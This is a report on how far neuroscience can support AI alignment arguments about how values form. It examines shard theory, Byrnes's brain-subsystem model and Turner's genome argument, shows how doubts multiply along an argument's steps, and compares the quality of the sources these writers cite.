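# Evidential standards for neuroscience in AI alignment arguments about how values form

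## Why alignment writers turn to the brain

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is usually described as the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that misalignment arises when people specify a system's objectives wrongly, or when the system and the people who rely on it have different information. The standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a very capable system whose only goal is to produce paper clips, and which pursues that goal even when this harms human health and safety. Such a system need not be hostile, because the harm can arise simply from its designers specifying one thing they wanted and leaving out the rest. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call the problem urgent because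 people increasingly delegate consequential tasks to AI agents whose work is hard to supervise.

Much alignment research studies how to train, test and oversee AI systems. Some writers start from people instead. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes humans as "the only known agents capable of general intelligence", meaning roughly the ability to learn and act across very different kinds of task. Humans also acquire values. A newborn has no idea of a friend, a fair trial or a clean river, but an adult may give up a great deal for any of them. This report uses "value formation" to mean the process by which a person, animal or AI system comes to care about particular things. Anyone who understood that process in humans would have the only available worked example of a general intelligence acquiring values.

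On the podcast AXRP (2023), Quintin Pope, then a PhD student in computer science at Oregon State University, gave two reasons for studying how human values form. The modest reason is that people who want AI to respect human values ought to know what those values are and how they arise. The more ambitious one is that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same process that forms them in people. Pope compared this to reproducing a painting without knowing which of its features matter. A photograph captures every visible detail but misses the brushwork and the smell of the paint. A second painter matches the colours less exactly but gets some of those other features right without having thought of them. Pope prefers the painter because he worries about the features of human values that nobody has thought to write down. The host, Daniel Filan, objected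 that a camera gives much finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope agreed that the analogy fails on this point, but answered that AI has no equivalent of the camera, because there is no working alternative to deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks.

The modest reason requires neuroscience to provide only a fair description of people. The ambitious one requires a description accurate enough to copy, and brains and AI systems similar enough for the copy to work. It also requires people to be worth copying, which is far from obvious because they wage war and favour their own kin. Mineault and colleagues respond to this objection by proposing to select useful properties, such as the capacity for cooperation, rather than copy everything.

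### Parts of the brain and kinds of learning

The arguments refer to a few brain regions and to dopamine, a chemical messenger. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and perception, planning and language depend heavily on it. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives signals from it, and helps in choosing actions and learning which ones lead to reward. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes. The hypothalamus, a small structure just above the brainstem, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones, and is involved in mating, aggression and parental care. Many of the neurons that release dopamine have their cell bodies in the upper brainstem and send fibres to the striatum and cortex.

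Two kinds of learning matter as well, and both terms come from computing. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself. A reward signal, in a brain or a program, is one that makes the behaviour or thoughts leading up to it more likely to recur. Many such programs also learn to predict how much reward is coming, and they learn from the error in that prediction:

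δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the total future reward the program predicted a moment ago, V(s′) is its prediction now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. An unexpected sip of juice produces a positive error. Once a tone reliably precedes the juice, the error occurs at the tone, and the fully expected juice produces none. In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone recalls that this formula excited neuroscientists because the responses of some dopamine neurons, though not necessarily all, closely parallel it.

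In self-supervised learning, a program learns without reward by predicting data that is hidden from it or has yet to arrive. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text. The proposed counterpart in the brain is the constant prediction of upcoming input from the eyes, ears and body.

### Where human values are supposed to come from

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016; journal version 2017), an early paper in this literature, treats human values as inherited mammalian values, with human cognition and several millennia of social and cultural evolution added later. For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay borrow seven emotional systems from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Most of these can be roughly linked to particular brain regions or chemicals. Seeking is linked to dopamine, for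 example, and care to the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin.

Sarma and Hay proposed using the list in inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI system needs an initial guess about what people want, which it refines by watching what they do. A household robot with a poor initial guess might recognize that the family cat is nutritious but not that the family loves it. Sarma and Hay argue that a guess based on the emotions mammals share would let the system learn from fewer examples and so make fewer such mistakes. They acknowledge leaving out the controversies in comparative neuroanatomy. A follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), calls the three-part split "simply one possible framing" and proposes replicating the underlying science.

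Shard theory gives learning a much larger share. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, set it out in a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong. Alex Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the central claim: values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which reinforcement has formed. The theory makes three assumptions about the brain:

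1. The cortex starts life with roughly random local wiring, so the genome stores little specific knowledge or behaviour there.
2. The brain does self-supervised learning, and builds up a model of the world by predicting its senses.
3. The brain does reinforcement learning, driven by simple reward circuits that the genome does specify.

Pope and Turner combine the three in a story about a baby and juice. The baby has an inborn circuit that gives reward for sugar on the tongue. At first its movements are close to random. One day it happens to grab a juice pouch, some juice reaches its mouth, and the circuit fires. Learning then strengthens whatever was active in the brain just before, something like "pouch in view, so reach". After enough repetitions the baby has a small disposition, called a juice shard, that switches on around juice. Meanwhile self-supervised learning has taught the baby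 that things out of sight still exist. The shard can now draw on that knowledge, and it favours any plan that the baby's model of the world predicts will end in juice, such as turning round and crawling to the pouch behind. Pope and Turner call this bidding for plans, and several shards may bid at once.

On this account, the baby comes to want juice, not the firing of its reward circuit. Reward shaped the desire without becoming the thing desired, and one of the posts is titled *Reward is not the optimization target*. CHAI's summary applies the same pattern to friendship. When a friend smiles, reward follows and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as "tell a joke". The juice story is a thought experiment rather than an observation of a real infant, so it shows how the three assumptions could produce a value but not whether they do.

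Pope later softened the assumptions. Pope told AXRP that the genome specifies some regions of cortex more than others, and that infants probably have an inborn tendency to look at faces, which doesn't fit neatly into either kind of learning. Filan raised the twin studies, in which twins raised apart still have similar preferences. Pope's starting guess was that any trait is about half genetic and half environmental, with the genes working mostly through the reward circuits. For example, a person whose circuits weight sugar heavily will probably come to like sweets. Pope found it harder to explain how genes might influence religiosity through the reward circuits.

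Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, divides the brain along similar lines. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2022; last revised January 2026) assigns more than 90% of the brain by volume to a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Byrnes says these parts learn from scratch, by which he means that a brain part or program gives no useful output until it has learned within its own lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which holds the inborn reflexes and drives and sends the learning parts their reward signals. A human and a squirrel can therefore run much the same learning process and end up with different interests, because the human brainstem rewards social standing and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts.

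The division explains why the brain would process vision twice. Mice flee from an expanding dark shape overhead, which usually means a bird. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, evolution cannot wire that reaction to it, because the neurons that will come to represent birds are not fixed in advance. The detector must then be in the brainstem, where the wiring is predictable. The same reasoning makes human values hard to explain, because people feel shame in front of a colleague they admire even though no brainstem circuit contains the concept of a colleague.

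Marblestone, who trained in biophysics and works at Convergent Research, devotes much of the Asterisk essay to Byrnes's solution. Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, probably in and around the striatum. Each one learns to predict a single response of the Steering Subsystem, such as crying, goosebumps or laughter, from activity in the cortex. Inputs that improve the prediction keep their connections, while the other connections fade. A laughter circuit that first responds to tickling can thus come to respond to a joke. Marblestone finds the proposal promising and cites studies of songbirds, flies and the mouse hypothalamus in support, but describes it as "far from validated in its details".

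These accounts overlap a good deal but differ on the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Sarma and Hay place part of the rage and fear systems there and count it among the ancient structures that mammals share. Byrnes puts it in the part of the brain that learns from scratch. A programmer who wanted to copy the inborn portion of human values would therefore get a different list of components from each account.

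### From brains to AI systems

Pope and Byrnes agree on much of the neuroscience but disagree about what it implies for AI. Pope sees a "startling degree of convergence" between brains and language models. In Pope's view, both get most of their ability from prediction, and a little reinforcement learning directs that ability toward useful ends. Byrnes has in mind a future kind of AI that would learn as the brain does, continually and from reward. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes calls language models and reinforcement-learning agents "profoundly different algorithm classes" and warns against extrapolating from one to the other. Marblestone says that if large language models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

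Byrnes is also by far the more pessimistic of the two. Programmers can put whatever they like into a reward function, and Byrnes expects them to choose convenient targets, such as a growing bank balance, and to leave out the drives behind human sympathy and guilt, which nobody yet knows how to write as code. Research on what the human reward function contains would help, but in the series' concluding post Byrnes estimates that neuroscientists have written practically no papers on this, compared with thousands on how the brain learns from reward.

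Mineault and colleagues take a broader view, assessing eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. The fifteen authors include working neuroscientists as well as Marblestone. Only some of the approaches concern values, such as inferring the brain's reward functions from data. Others deal with robust vision or with methods for inspecting artificial networks. The authors note that many of the proposals are still embryonic and appear in white papers and blog posts. One of them made the case for neuroscience's role in AI safety to fellow neuroscientists in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, but conceded that many of the mental abilities most relevant to safety are "poorly characterized".

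Some papers from 2026 have begun to rely on measurement rather than analogy. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large AI models directly on recordings from human brains, including regions that assign value, in the hope of correcting the models' imperfect alignment. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) converts a published result on guilt between people into a weight in the reward of artificial agents, and reports that a weight of this size brings the agents' choices closer to human ones. An error in the guilt result would carry over into the weight, whereas an error in a theory used only as inspiration may do no harm. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the older, more general argument that alignment must begin by asking where human values come from.

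Byrnes has meanwhile become more specific about which drives to borrow. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* focuses on Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's pleasure rewarding, and Approval Reward, which makes a friend's good opinion rewarding. Byrnes warns against copying either slavishly, because in people these drives have always come with a human body, culture and pace of life, and an AI system would have none of those.

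### Four steps at which the argument can fail

A researcher makes a finding, someone else retells it, a writer applies it to humans, and that writer or another applies it to AI. A mistake at any step undermines the conclusion, so modest doubts add up quickly. If each step independently had an 80% chance of being sound, all four would be sound about 41% of the time.

An example Pope gave on AXRP is relevant to all four. Pope said that experimenters squirted very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. An injection then put the rats' bodies into a state like severe salt deprivation. They immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although every earlier encounter had been unpleasant. Pope took this as a sign that inborn circuits can act on what an animal has learned and make part of it attractive.

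The original finding may be unreliable, because the experimenters may have used too few animals or the injection may have changed something besides the appetite for salt. The retelling may also have introduced errors. Pope named neither the experimenters nor the compound, and drew the interpretation partly from a blog post by Byrnes, so listeners heard about the experiment at second or third hand. Losing a detail, such as what exactly the rats approached, could change what the result supports.

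Applying animal findings to humans is a bigger step than it may seem. The need for salt is old and simple, but Pope went on to suggest that similar circuits might track a feeling like awe and so incline some people towards religion. Byrnes makes a similar inference. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that direct aggression and others that direct parenting. Byrnes "fully" expects the same of humans and traces the human wish for justice to the same source.

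Finally, Pope compared the rats' mechanism to language models that learn from text in which good and bad behaviour is labelled, so that a user can later request the good kind. Both systems change their behaviour in response to a signal, but the rat's signal comes from the state of its own body, in a form set by evolution, while the model's labels depend on what its programmers decided was good.

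## How much an argument depends on its neuroscience

If someone repeated the salt experiment and the rats ignored the sprayer, Pope would lose a vivid example, but most of shard theory would be unaffected. If the brain turned out to do no reinforcement learning, however, shard theory could no longer explain where values come from. That the brain does reinforcement learning is therefore a decisive premise of shard theory, meaning one without which the argument's conclusion has no support. A reader can find decisive premises by supposing each premise false in turn and checking whether any reason to believe the conclusion remains.

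### Three kinds of borrowed claim

The evidence a premise needs depends on the kind of claim it is. An existence claim is a claim that something happens, for example that humans reliably come to care about others. Observing how people behave in enough different societies is sufficient to support that claim, so it doesn't need evidence from neuroscience.

Alignment writers can make substantial arguments from existence claims alone, without any facts about neurons. In the discussion below *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022), for example, Turner relays Pope's argument about 1,024 people picked at random and ranked by how much they care about others. The person at the top will care far more than the person in the middle, and picking one person out of 1,024 takes only ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A fairly small amount of selection on genes and upbringing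 should therefore make people much more caring. The same selection would not make people fly, because nobody can fly even slightly. A commenter replied that selection for caring works because humans start out well above chance, not because they vary, since agents drawn at random from all possible agents would vary too, and probably none of them would care about people.

A mechanism claim is about how something happens, for example that reward strengthens the thoughts that preceded it. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so experimenters can't tell them apart just by watching. They have to intervene, say by giving a reward after one action and withholding it after another, or by blocking the reward signal to see whether the learning stops. This is much easier with a lever press than with a thought. In the salt experiment, the rats' behaviour isn't in dispute, but the mechanism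 is. Filan pointed out that the rats can't simply have been strengthening whatever earned reward, since the sprayer had only ever been unpleasant, so they must have stored what kind of outcome it gave. Pope didn't see this as very different from ordinary reinforcement learning, because he thought the brain was just selecting behaviour by a different measure of reward, one tied to salt.

Claims about place or quantity concern where in the brain something happens, or how much of the brain does it. One example is Byrnes's claim that more than 90% of the brain learns from scratch. Supporting it requires measuring the volume of each part, which is the easier task, and showing that each part learns from scratch in humans. Each part needs its own evidence because a result from one well-studied area may not hold for its neighbours. The exact figure often matters little, though. If it were 70%, Byrnes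 could still describe a large learning system steered by a smaller inborn one. An argument that no inborn drive has its circuitry in the cortex is easier to refute, because one clear exception would be enough.

### Turner's argument about the genome

Turner's post is a good test case because it argues from where concepts are stored to where values come from. Turner begins with a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows which of its circuits will hold that concept, so nobody can write a program in advance that counts the trees the AI believes exist. Turner argues that, for the same reason, genes can't build a circuit that fires when and only when a person is thinking about death. Turner extends this to thoughts about family, to noticing that someone has higher status, and to sunk costs, where people persist with something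 because of what they have already spent on it.

With the use that shard theorists make of it, the argument has five steps:

1. Learned concepts have no fixed neural address, meaning no location that genes could specify in advance.
2. Genes can wire circuits only to fixed addresses, such as the cells that carry signals out of the eye.
3. So genes cannot directly attach value to a concept such as death.
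4. So simple reward circuits plus learning must do the work.
5. AI systems might form their values in a similar way.

Byrnes calls the same difficulty, in the case of feelings such as shame in front of a colleague, a "symbol grounding problem" in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022; last revised March 2025). He argues that saying learning makes the connection doesn't solve the problem unless one can also name the signal that indicates when the learned connection is right.

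### Do learned concepts have an address?

Turner's main reason for the first step is that the cortex probably starts with random local wiring. Turner notes that values could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex did not learn from scratch, so this premise is not essential. Turner also notes that the brain area that handles language varies from person to person.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from vision. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, review research on patches of visual cortex that respond mainly to one category, such as faces. In one experiment, carers who wore masks raised monkeys for a year without letting them see a face. The monkeys developed patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places but none for faces, so face patches depend on experience. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart also developed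 patches for the symbols, and these formed in consistent locations. Similarly, children who had played a great deal of Pokémon had regions that responded to its characters. Evolution can't have reserved a region for Pokémon, and Arcaro and Livingstone think that maps of the visual field, present at birth, determine where such patches form. For example, face patches develop in the parts of the map for the centre of gaze, which respond more to small curved shapes.

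If learned categories turn up in predictable places in the brain, genes could in principle wire something to those places. Turner objected that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit aimed at the usual location of "person" would miss, and yet blind people care about others. A commenter doubted that this was decisive, because nobody knows how such physical differences relate to what the brain is computing. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) give a further reason for doubt in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*. They taught people who had been blind from early in life to recognise simple faces converted into sound. The sounds preferentially activated the left fusiform face area, one of the regions that respond to faces in sighted people, so at least that region seems to be in its usual place.

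Turner's best reply is about scale. A face patch in a monkey contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a circuit wired to all of them would respond to faces in general, not specifically to one's sister. Byrnes accepts that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to within a millimetre, but thinks it unlikely that the same individual neurons store it in each person. Turner is probably right about abstract ideas and individual neurons, but the argument is much weaker for broad visual categories.

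### Indirect routes from genes to concepts

The second step faces a more serious objection, because genes can fix where a connection ends while learning determines where it begins. Byrnes illustrates this with newly hatched geese, which follow whatever large object they see during a few hours of their first day. In this sketch, a simple detector in the brainstem fires at anything roughly mother-like, even a boot, and trains a second circuit to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. The training stops for good after the critical period. The second circuit then recognises one particular object and sends its output along a connection that the genes laid down, so the genes don't need to specify what the mother looks like. Byrnes thinks the sketch is plausible but admits to not having read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct.

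*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) applies the idea to concepts. In its example, an inborn detector responds to something skittering by making the person jittery. One of Byrnes's Thought Assessors learns to predict that reaction, and later the word "spider" or a certain corner of the basement can trigger it. The detector also pulls the person's attention to the spider; otherwise, they might learn to be nervous about whatever they had been daydreaming of. Byrnes proposes that inborn circuits can detect in a similar way that a person is thinking about someone else. He calls this part of the theory "rock-solid in my mind", but considers the specific social instincts built on it much more speculative. The 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the whole theory as a sketch.

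Commenters on Turner's post suggested other routes. Genes might pick out death by a few rough constraints: it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. The neurons that fit these constraints best would get the connection. Or genes might work through the brain's sense of the body's internal state. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates older circuits for fear and fighting, and the cortex, which constantly predicts the body's state, learns to account for them when planning.

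Turner answered that imprinting starts from things the animal can see, so the information was always accessible, and asked what signal could reliably pick out a thought like "someone is cheating me". Turner replied to the suggestion about the body with "Do we... know this?" That is the right question, since most of these proposals show only what genes could do. But the second step is a claim about what genes can't do, and one working indirect route would refute it. Pope accepts something close to such a route, having told Filan that genes could locate anger by finding what in a person's model of the world is associated with both hunger and pain, because anger is likely to be in the overlap.

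Turner has changed position on this more than once, but never because of a new finding about the brain. In the original post, Turner put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner gave about 8% to the broader possibility that genes have access to several interesting mental events. Turner lowered this to 3% in August 2022, partly because of arguments from the 1950s that chicks' supposedly innate pecking develops from movements they make inside the egg. In October 2024 Turner raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a way of training artificial networks so that what they learn from chosen data ends up in a chosen part of the network.

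### What "directly" means

The third step depends on the word "directly", and one commenter called the idea of direct specification ill-defined. The commenter proposed something more exact. Let g be a person's genes and e their environment, which together produce a brain, f(g, e). Let h pick out some property of that brain, such as how much its owner fears death:

p = h(f(g, e))

One can then ask whether genes (g) or environment (e) give more information about a trait (p), or whether it is easier to change p by changing g or by changing e. The second question suits universal values better, because if everyone had exactly the same fear of death, neither genes nor environment would give any information about it.

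Turner kept to a narrower meaning. Almost everyone develops neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges, but Turner counts these as reliably learned, not directly specified. Pope defended the distinction because alignment researchers would want to copy the mechanism, so it matters which one the genes use. That's reasonable, but it makes the third step much more modest than the post's title suggests. Genes could strongly and predictably influence what people value even if those values met Turner's definition of inaccessibility. Death may also be a poor example, because there may be no inborn fear to explain. Pope notes that children often have to be told that death is bad, and that anyone who values other things already has reason to dislike it.

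### From reward circuits to AI values

The fourth step argues by elimination, so it can fail if the list of alternatives is incomplete. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The heritability of human values*, criticises shard theory for leaning towards a "Blank Slate" view of human nature. One of its points is that genetic differences account for more of the variation in behavioural traits as people get older, whereas one might expect their influence to fade with experience. Byrnes finds this pattern unsurprising, because a sheltered child can't yet like things they have never come across, while an adult has had years to find a way of life that suits their inborn rewards. Twin studies can't easily separate the two explanations, because twins could be equally alike whether genes hard-wired a value or only adjusted the reward for it.

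The word "simple" is also open to dispute. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. People have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genes can't specify each connection, but they can encode a lot of intricate machinery, and it doesn't all have to be reward circuitry. A commenter mentioned research suggesting that human vision prioritizes shapes like those of snakes and spiders, which gives people more chances to learn to fear them.

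Someone convinced that people are born wanting admiration could also argue in reverse that if learning from scratch makes such a wish impossible, then perhaps the brain doesn't learn from scratch. Byrnes concedes that this is "a possible answer" but thinks it's wrong, largely because indirect routes seem able to produce the wish. His defence of learning from scratch therefore relies on the same routes that weaken Turner's second step.

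The step to AI is only that AI values *might* form similarly, which is easy to accept but doesn't support much. A designer would need a stronger claim. One commenter argued that whatever method the genes use probably works because human concepts are fairly alike, and could fail in a much more capable AI with stranger concepts. Another noted that evolution can tolerate failures in some individuals, while AI designers might need a better guarantee. Pope replied that human values hold up well under change. Blind people have much the same morals as sighted people despite growing up with very different sensory input, and students don't stop caring about their friends when they learn quantum physics. These are good examples of values surviving a change in data or concepts. But a blind person presumably has much the same inborn reward circuits as everyone else, so the examples are weak evidence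 about a system whose rewards are different.

### A claim that few findings could overturn

Shard theory itself assumes comparatively little about reward. Pope and Turner claim that the brain does reinforcement learning "in some fashion" but don't specify how. Their claim would still be true if neuroscientists revised their account of dopamine, attributed part of the learning to the cortex instead of the striatum, or discovered several reward signals where people had assumed one. It would be false only if reward had no such role in human learning, which hardly anyone believes.

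Because the claim is so general, it predicts very little. It does not specify how far back in time a reward's effect extends, which of the many thoughts active at that moment it strengthens, or whether it can affect a thought about something absent. The story of the baby and the juice depends on the answers to all three. The claim can support an equally general conclusion, such as that rewards during childhood influence what adults want. But the conclusion that a particular training schedule will give an AI a lasting concern for people depends on details that "in some fashion" leaves out, and each of those details needs its own evidence.

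### Multiplying confidences

Putting numbers on the steps makes it easier to see where an argument is weak. Suppose a reader of Turner's argument is 0.9 confident that learned concepts have no fixed address, 0.7 that genes have no other way to reach them, 0.8 that simple reward circuits plus learning then do the work, and 0.6 that AI values form similarly. The third step needs no number of its own, because it follows from the two before it. These figures are only an illustration:

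0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.3024, or about 0.30

Someone who finds every step more likely than not should therefore give the whole chain less than one chance in three. Better evidence about AI would help more than better evidence about neural addresses. Raising the confidence about AI from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring the product to 0.45, while becoming certain about neural addresses would raise it only to 0.34. Turner's revisions had an effect of similar size. A 3% chance that genes reach such concepts corresponds roughly to 0.97 for the second step, which gives a product of 0.42, and a 30% chance corresponds to 0.7.

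The multiplication is correct if each number after the first is the reader's confidence in that step *given* that the earlier ones hold. People tend to judge each step separately instead, and then the product can be badly off. If the other three steps were sure to hold whenever the least likely one did, the chance that all four hold would be 0.6. It could also be zero, because the chances of failure (0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4) add up to 1, so at least one step could fail in every case.

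The steps in this argument are clearly dependent. Random wiring in the cortex would support both the lack of fixed addresses and the need for learning to build values, so a reader who became convinced of it should become more confident in both. The resemblance between brains and AI systems also supports more than one step. When asked why anyone should believe this picture of the brain, Pope pointed out how hard it is to specify circuits by hand in artificial networks. Filan replied that this is evidence about the brain only for someone who already thinks the brain is similar to deep learning. Pope agreed and offered separate evidence, such as studies in which a language model's internal activity predicts brain recordings from people processing the same text. If the resemblance turned out to be superficial, the step to AI would fail and the case for the earlier steps would weaken.

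The product also leaves out other reasons to believe the conclusion. If the steps lead to the conclusion, a reader should have at least 0.30 confidence in it. A reader who would still give the conclusion a 0.5 chance if at least one step were false should give it 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 0.65, overall. For a claim about how AI systems form values, independent evidence could come from training AI systems under different rewards and testing what they then pursue. With enough of that evidence, no premise about the brain would be decisive.

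## Primary studies, reviews and popular books

Most alignment writers who draw on neuroscience have read about the experiments rather than run them, so how much they can know about a result depends on the kind of document they read.

A primary study is a report by the people who made the observations or ran the experiment. It contains details that later accounts usually drop, such as how many animals took part, how many the researchers excluded, and what they compared the result with. Readers need these details to judge what the result can support. But a primary study also contains the researchers' interpretation, which can be wrong even when the data are sound. UCSF Decision Lab's *A Brief Guide to the Scientific Literature* gives an example. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of people making moral judgements, and gave the paper a title about "emotional engagement". According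 to the guide, both the title and the interpretation are wrong, because the network of brain regions that became active isn't particularly connected to emotion. Many later studies have found the same activation.

A review article is a scholarly paper that summarises primary studies and reports no new experiment. A good one shows whether different laboratories get the same result, which no single study can show. Some reviews are meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of many studies into one estimate. Reviews have to leave out most of the detail, though, and their writers choose which studies to discuss.

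A popular synthesis is a book, essay or post that tells general readers what a body of research shows. Its author can connect fields that specialists keep apart and say plainly what many findings might mean together. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, praises Byrnes's posts for this, calling them "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". Popular syntheses usually leave out the species studied, the size of the study and the disagreements among researchers. It can also be hard to tell the author's own theory from the summary of other people's work, and new vocabulary makes this worse. One critic of shard theory complained that most of its true claims had appeared elsewhere under other names, and that the new terms made the existing research harder to find.

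### Why neuroscientists start with reviews

Alignment writers have good reason to read reviews as well as primary studies. The UCSF Decision Lab advises newcomers to a topic to start with at least two or three good reviews, preferably from the last five to seven years and by different groups, rather than a stack of experimental papers. Newcomers can't yet tell which experiments are sound, and a review gives them a framework for judging a surprising result.

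One paper rarely settles a question, even when the researchers are careful and honest. Suppose that one in ten of the hypotheses tested in a field is true, and that studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and report an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 studies, 100 would test a true hypothesis, and 80 of those would detect the effect. The other 900 would test a false hypothesis, and 45 of those would report an effect anyway. So 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, would be wrong. If a second team independently repeated those 125 experiments, about 66 would give a positive result again, and only about two of those would be wrong.

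The people who write reviews are often influential in the field and tend to cite their own findings, partly because they have spent their careers on what they consider important. This biases reviews, so the guide recommends reading reviews from different groups, then reading the papers they keep mentioning. For an alignment writer, the papers most worth reading in full are the ones that support a decisive premise.

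### What shard theory cites

Pope and Turner cite sources for their three assumptions beside each one in the main text of their post and again in appendix A.3. In the main text, they support two of the assumptions with popular syntheses. For the claim that the cortex's local wiring is random, they refer readers to Byrnes's post on learning from scratch. For the claim that the brain learns by predicting its own input, they recommend *On Intelligence* (2004) by Jeff Hawkins, the computer engineer who developed the PalmPilot, and the science writer Sandra Blakeslee. That book presents Hawkins's own theory of the cortex, and ends with a list of predictions that could test it, rather than summarizing what neuroscientists had agreed on.

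The appendix adds laboratory research. For prediction, Pope and Turner mention spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection between two neurons strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. They also mention place cells, neurons in the hippocampus (a structure important for memory) that fire in the order of the places an animal is about to visit. For reinforcement, they point to conditioning experiments, recordings of dopamine neurons by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, and experiments that trigger reward signals artificially, for example with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light.

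The table lists these pointers. Pope and Turner often don't name the species, so the table gives the animals used in most of the relevant neuroscience.

| Assumption | Pointer | Type of source | Species | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random local wiring | Byrnes's posts (main text and A.3) | Popular synthesis | Several | Argument from many kinds of study |
| Random local wiring | Human babies are helpless (A.3) | None; the writers' own argument | Humans | Everyday observation |
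| Self-supervised learning | *On Intelligence* (main text) | Popular synthesis | Mainly mammals | Theory of the cortex |
| Self-supervised learning | Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (A.3) | Research literature | Mostly rodents | Recordings from neurons, often in slices of brain or in a dish |
| Self-supervised learning | Place cells (A.3) | Research literature | Mostly rats | Electrodes in the hippocampus |
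| Self-supervised learning | Predictive processing (A.3) | Theoretical framework | None in particular | Conditional argument |
| Reinforcement learning | Training captive animals with rewards (A.3) | Animal-care literature | Nonhuman primates | Behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning | Conditioning, including fear conditioning (A.3) | Research literature | Mostly rodents | Behaviour, with study of the brain structures involved |
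| Reinforcement learning | Learning to control a single neuron (A.3) | Research literature | Mice | Reward for changing the neuron's activity |
| Reinforcement learning | Dopamine and prediction error (A.3) | Research literature | Mostly monkeys | Electrodes near single dopamine neurons |
| Reinforcement learning | Artificial reward signals (A.3) | Research literature | Mostly rats and mice | Optogenetics and similar methods |

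The assumption about reinforcement learning has by far the best support, though it was also the least in doubt. The recordings show the right kind of signal, and the stimulation experiments show that producing such a signal changes an animal's later behavior.

The evidence for self-supervised learning is less direct. Strengthening connections in the order in which neurons fire could help a brain to predict, and place cells that fire along a future route look like a prediction. But neither finding shows that the brain compares its predictions with what happens and learns from the difference. Predictive processing is a family of theories according to which the brain does this. Pope and Turner correctly say that the brain does self-supervised learning if these theories are accurate, but they leave the reader to find out whether they are.

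The claim that the cortex is randomly wired has the least documentation. Apart from Byrnes's posts, A.3 offers only the observation that human babies are remarkably incompetent, which Pope and Turner themselves call weak evidence. This observation is also the only entry in the table specifically about humans. Byrnes cites primary studies, so readers can check those, but anyone who stops at the appendix is relying on one person's reading of a large literature. The agreement between shard theory and Byrnes adds little support, since one of shard theory's authors has acknowledged that the theory inherits a great deal from Byrnes's work and from private conversations with Byrnes, and that Byrnes knows much more neuroscience.

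To their credit, Pope and Turner point out several of these gaps. They describe the claim about wiring as Byrnes's conjecture. They left the form of reinforcement learning open partly, they explain, because they had trouble specifying a version that neurons could plausibly carry out. They have no citation for the idea that shards activate most strongly in situations like those that formed them, and say it comes from their intuitions about reinforcement learning, from introspection and from watching how people behave. Summaries by others tend to omit these caveats. CHAI describes shard theory as starting from "neuroscientifically grounded theories like predictive processing and reinforcement learning". That description is reasonable for reinforcement learning, but it makes the case for predictive processing sound stronger than the appendix does.

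Retelling can also make evidence look independent when it may not be. A commenter on the post noticed that the bidding between shards resembles an account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, in Stephan Guyenet's popular book *The Hungry Brain*. In that account, different regions of the lamprey's brain send the striatum competing bids, such as "mate" or "flee the predator", and the striatum lets the strongest one through. The commenter quoted the passage from Scott Alexander's review of the book and took it as independent corroboration of shard theory. But Byrnes also relies on research about the striatum, and shard theory relies on Byrnes, so the two accounts may partly share evidence. The lamprey finding had also passed through a book and a review before the commenter used it to support a theory of human values.

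### Do newborn babies copy faces?

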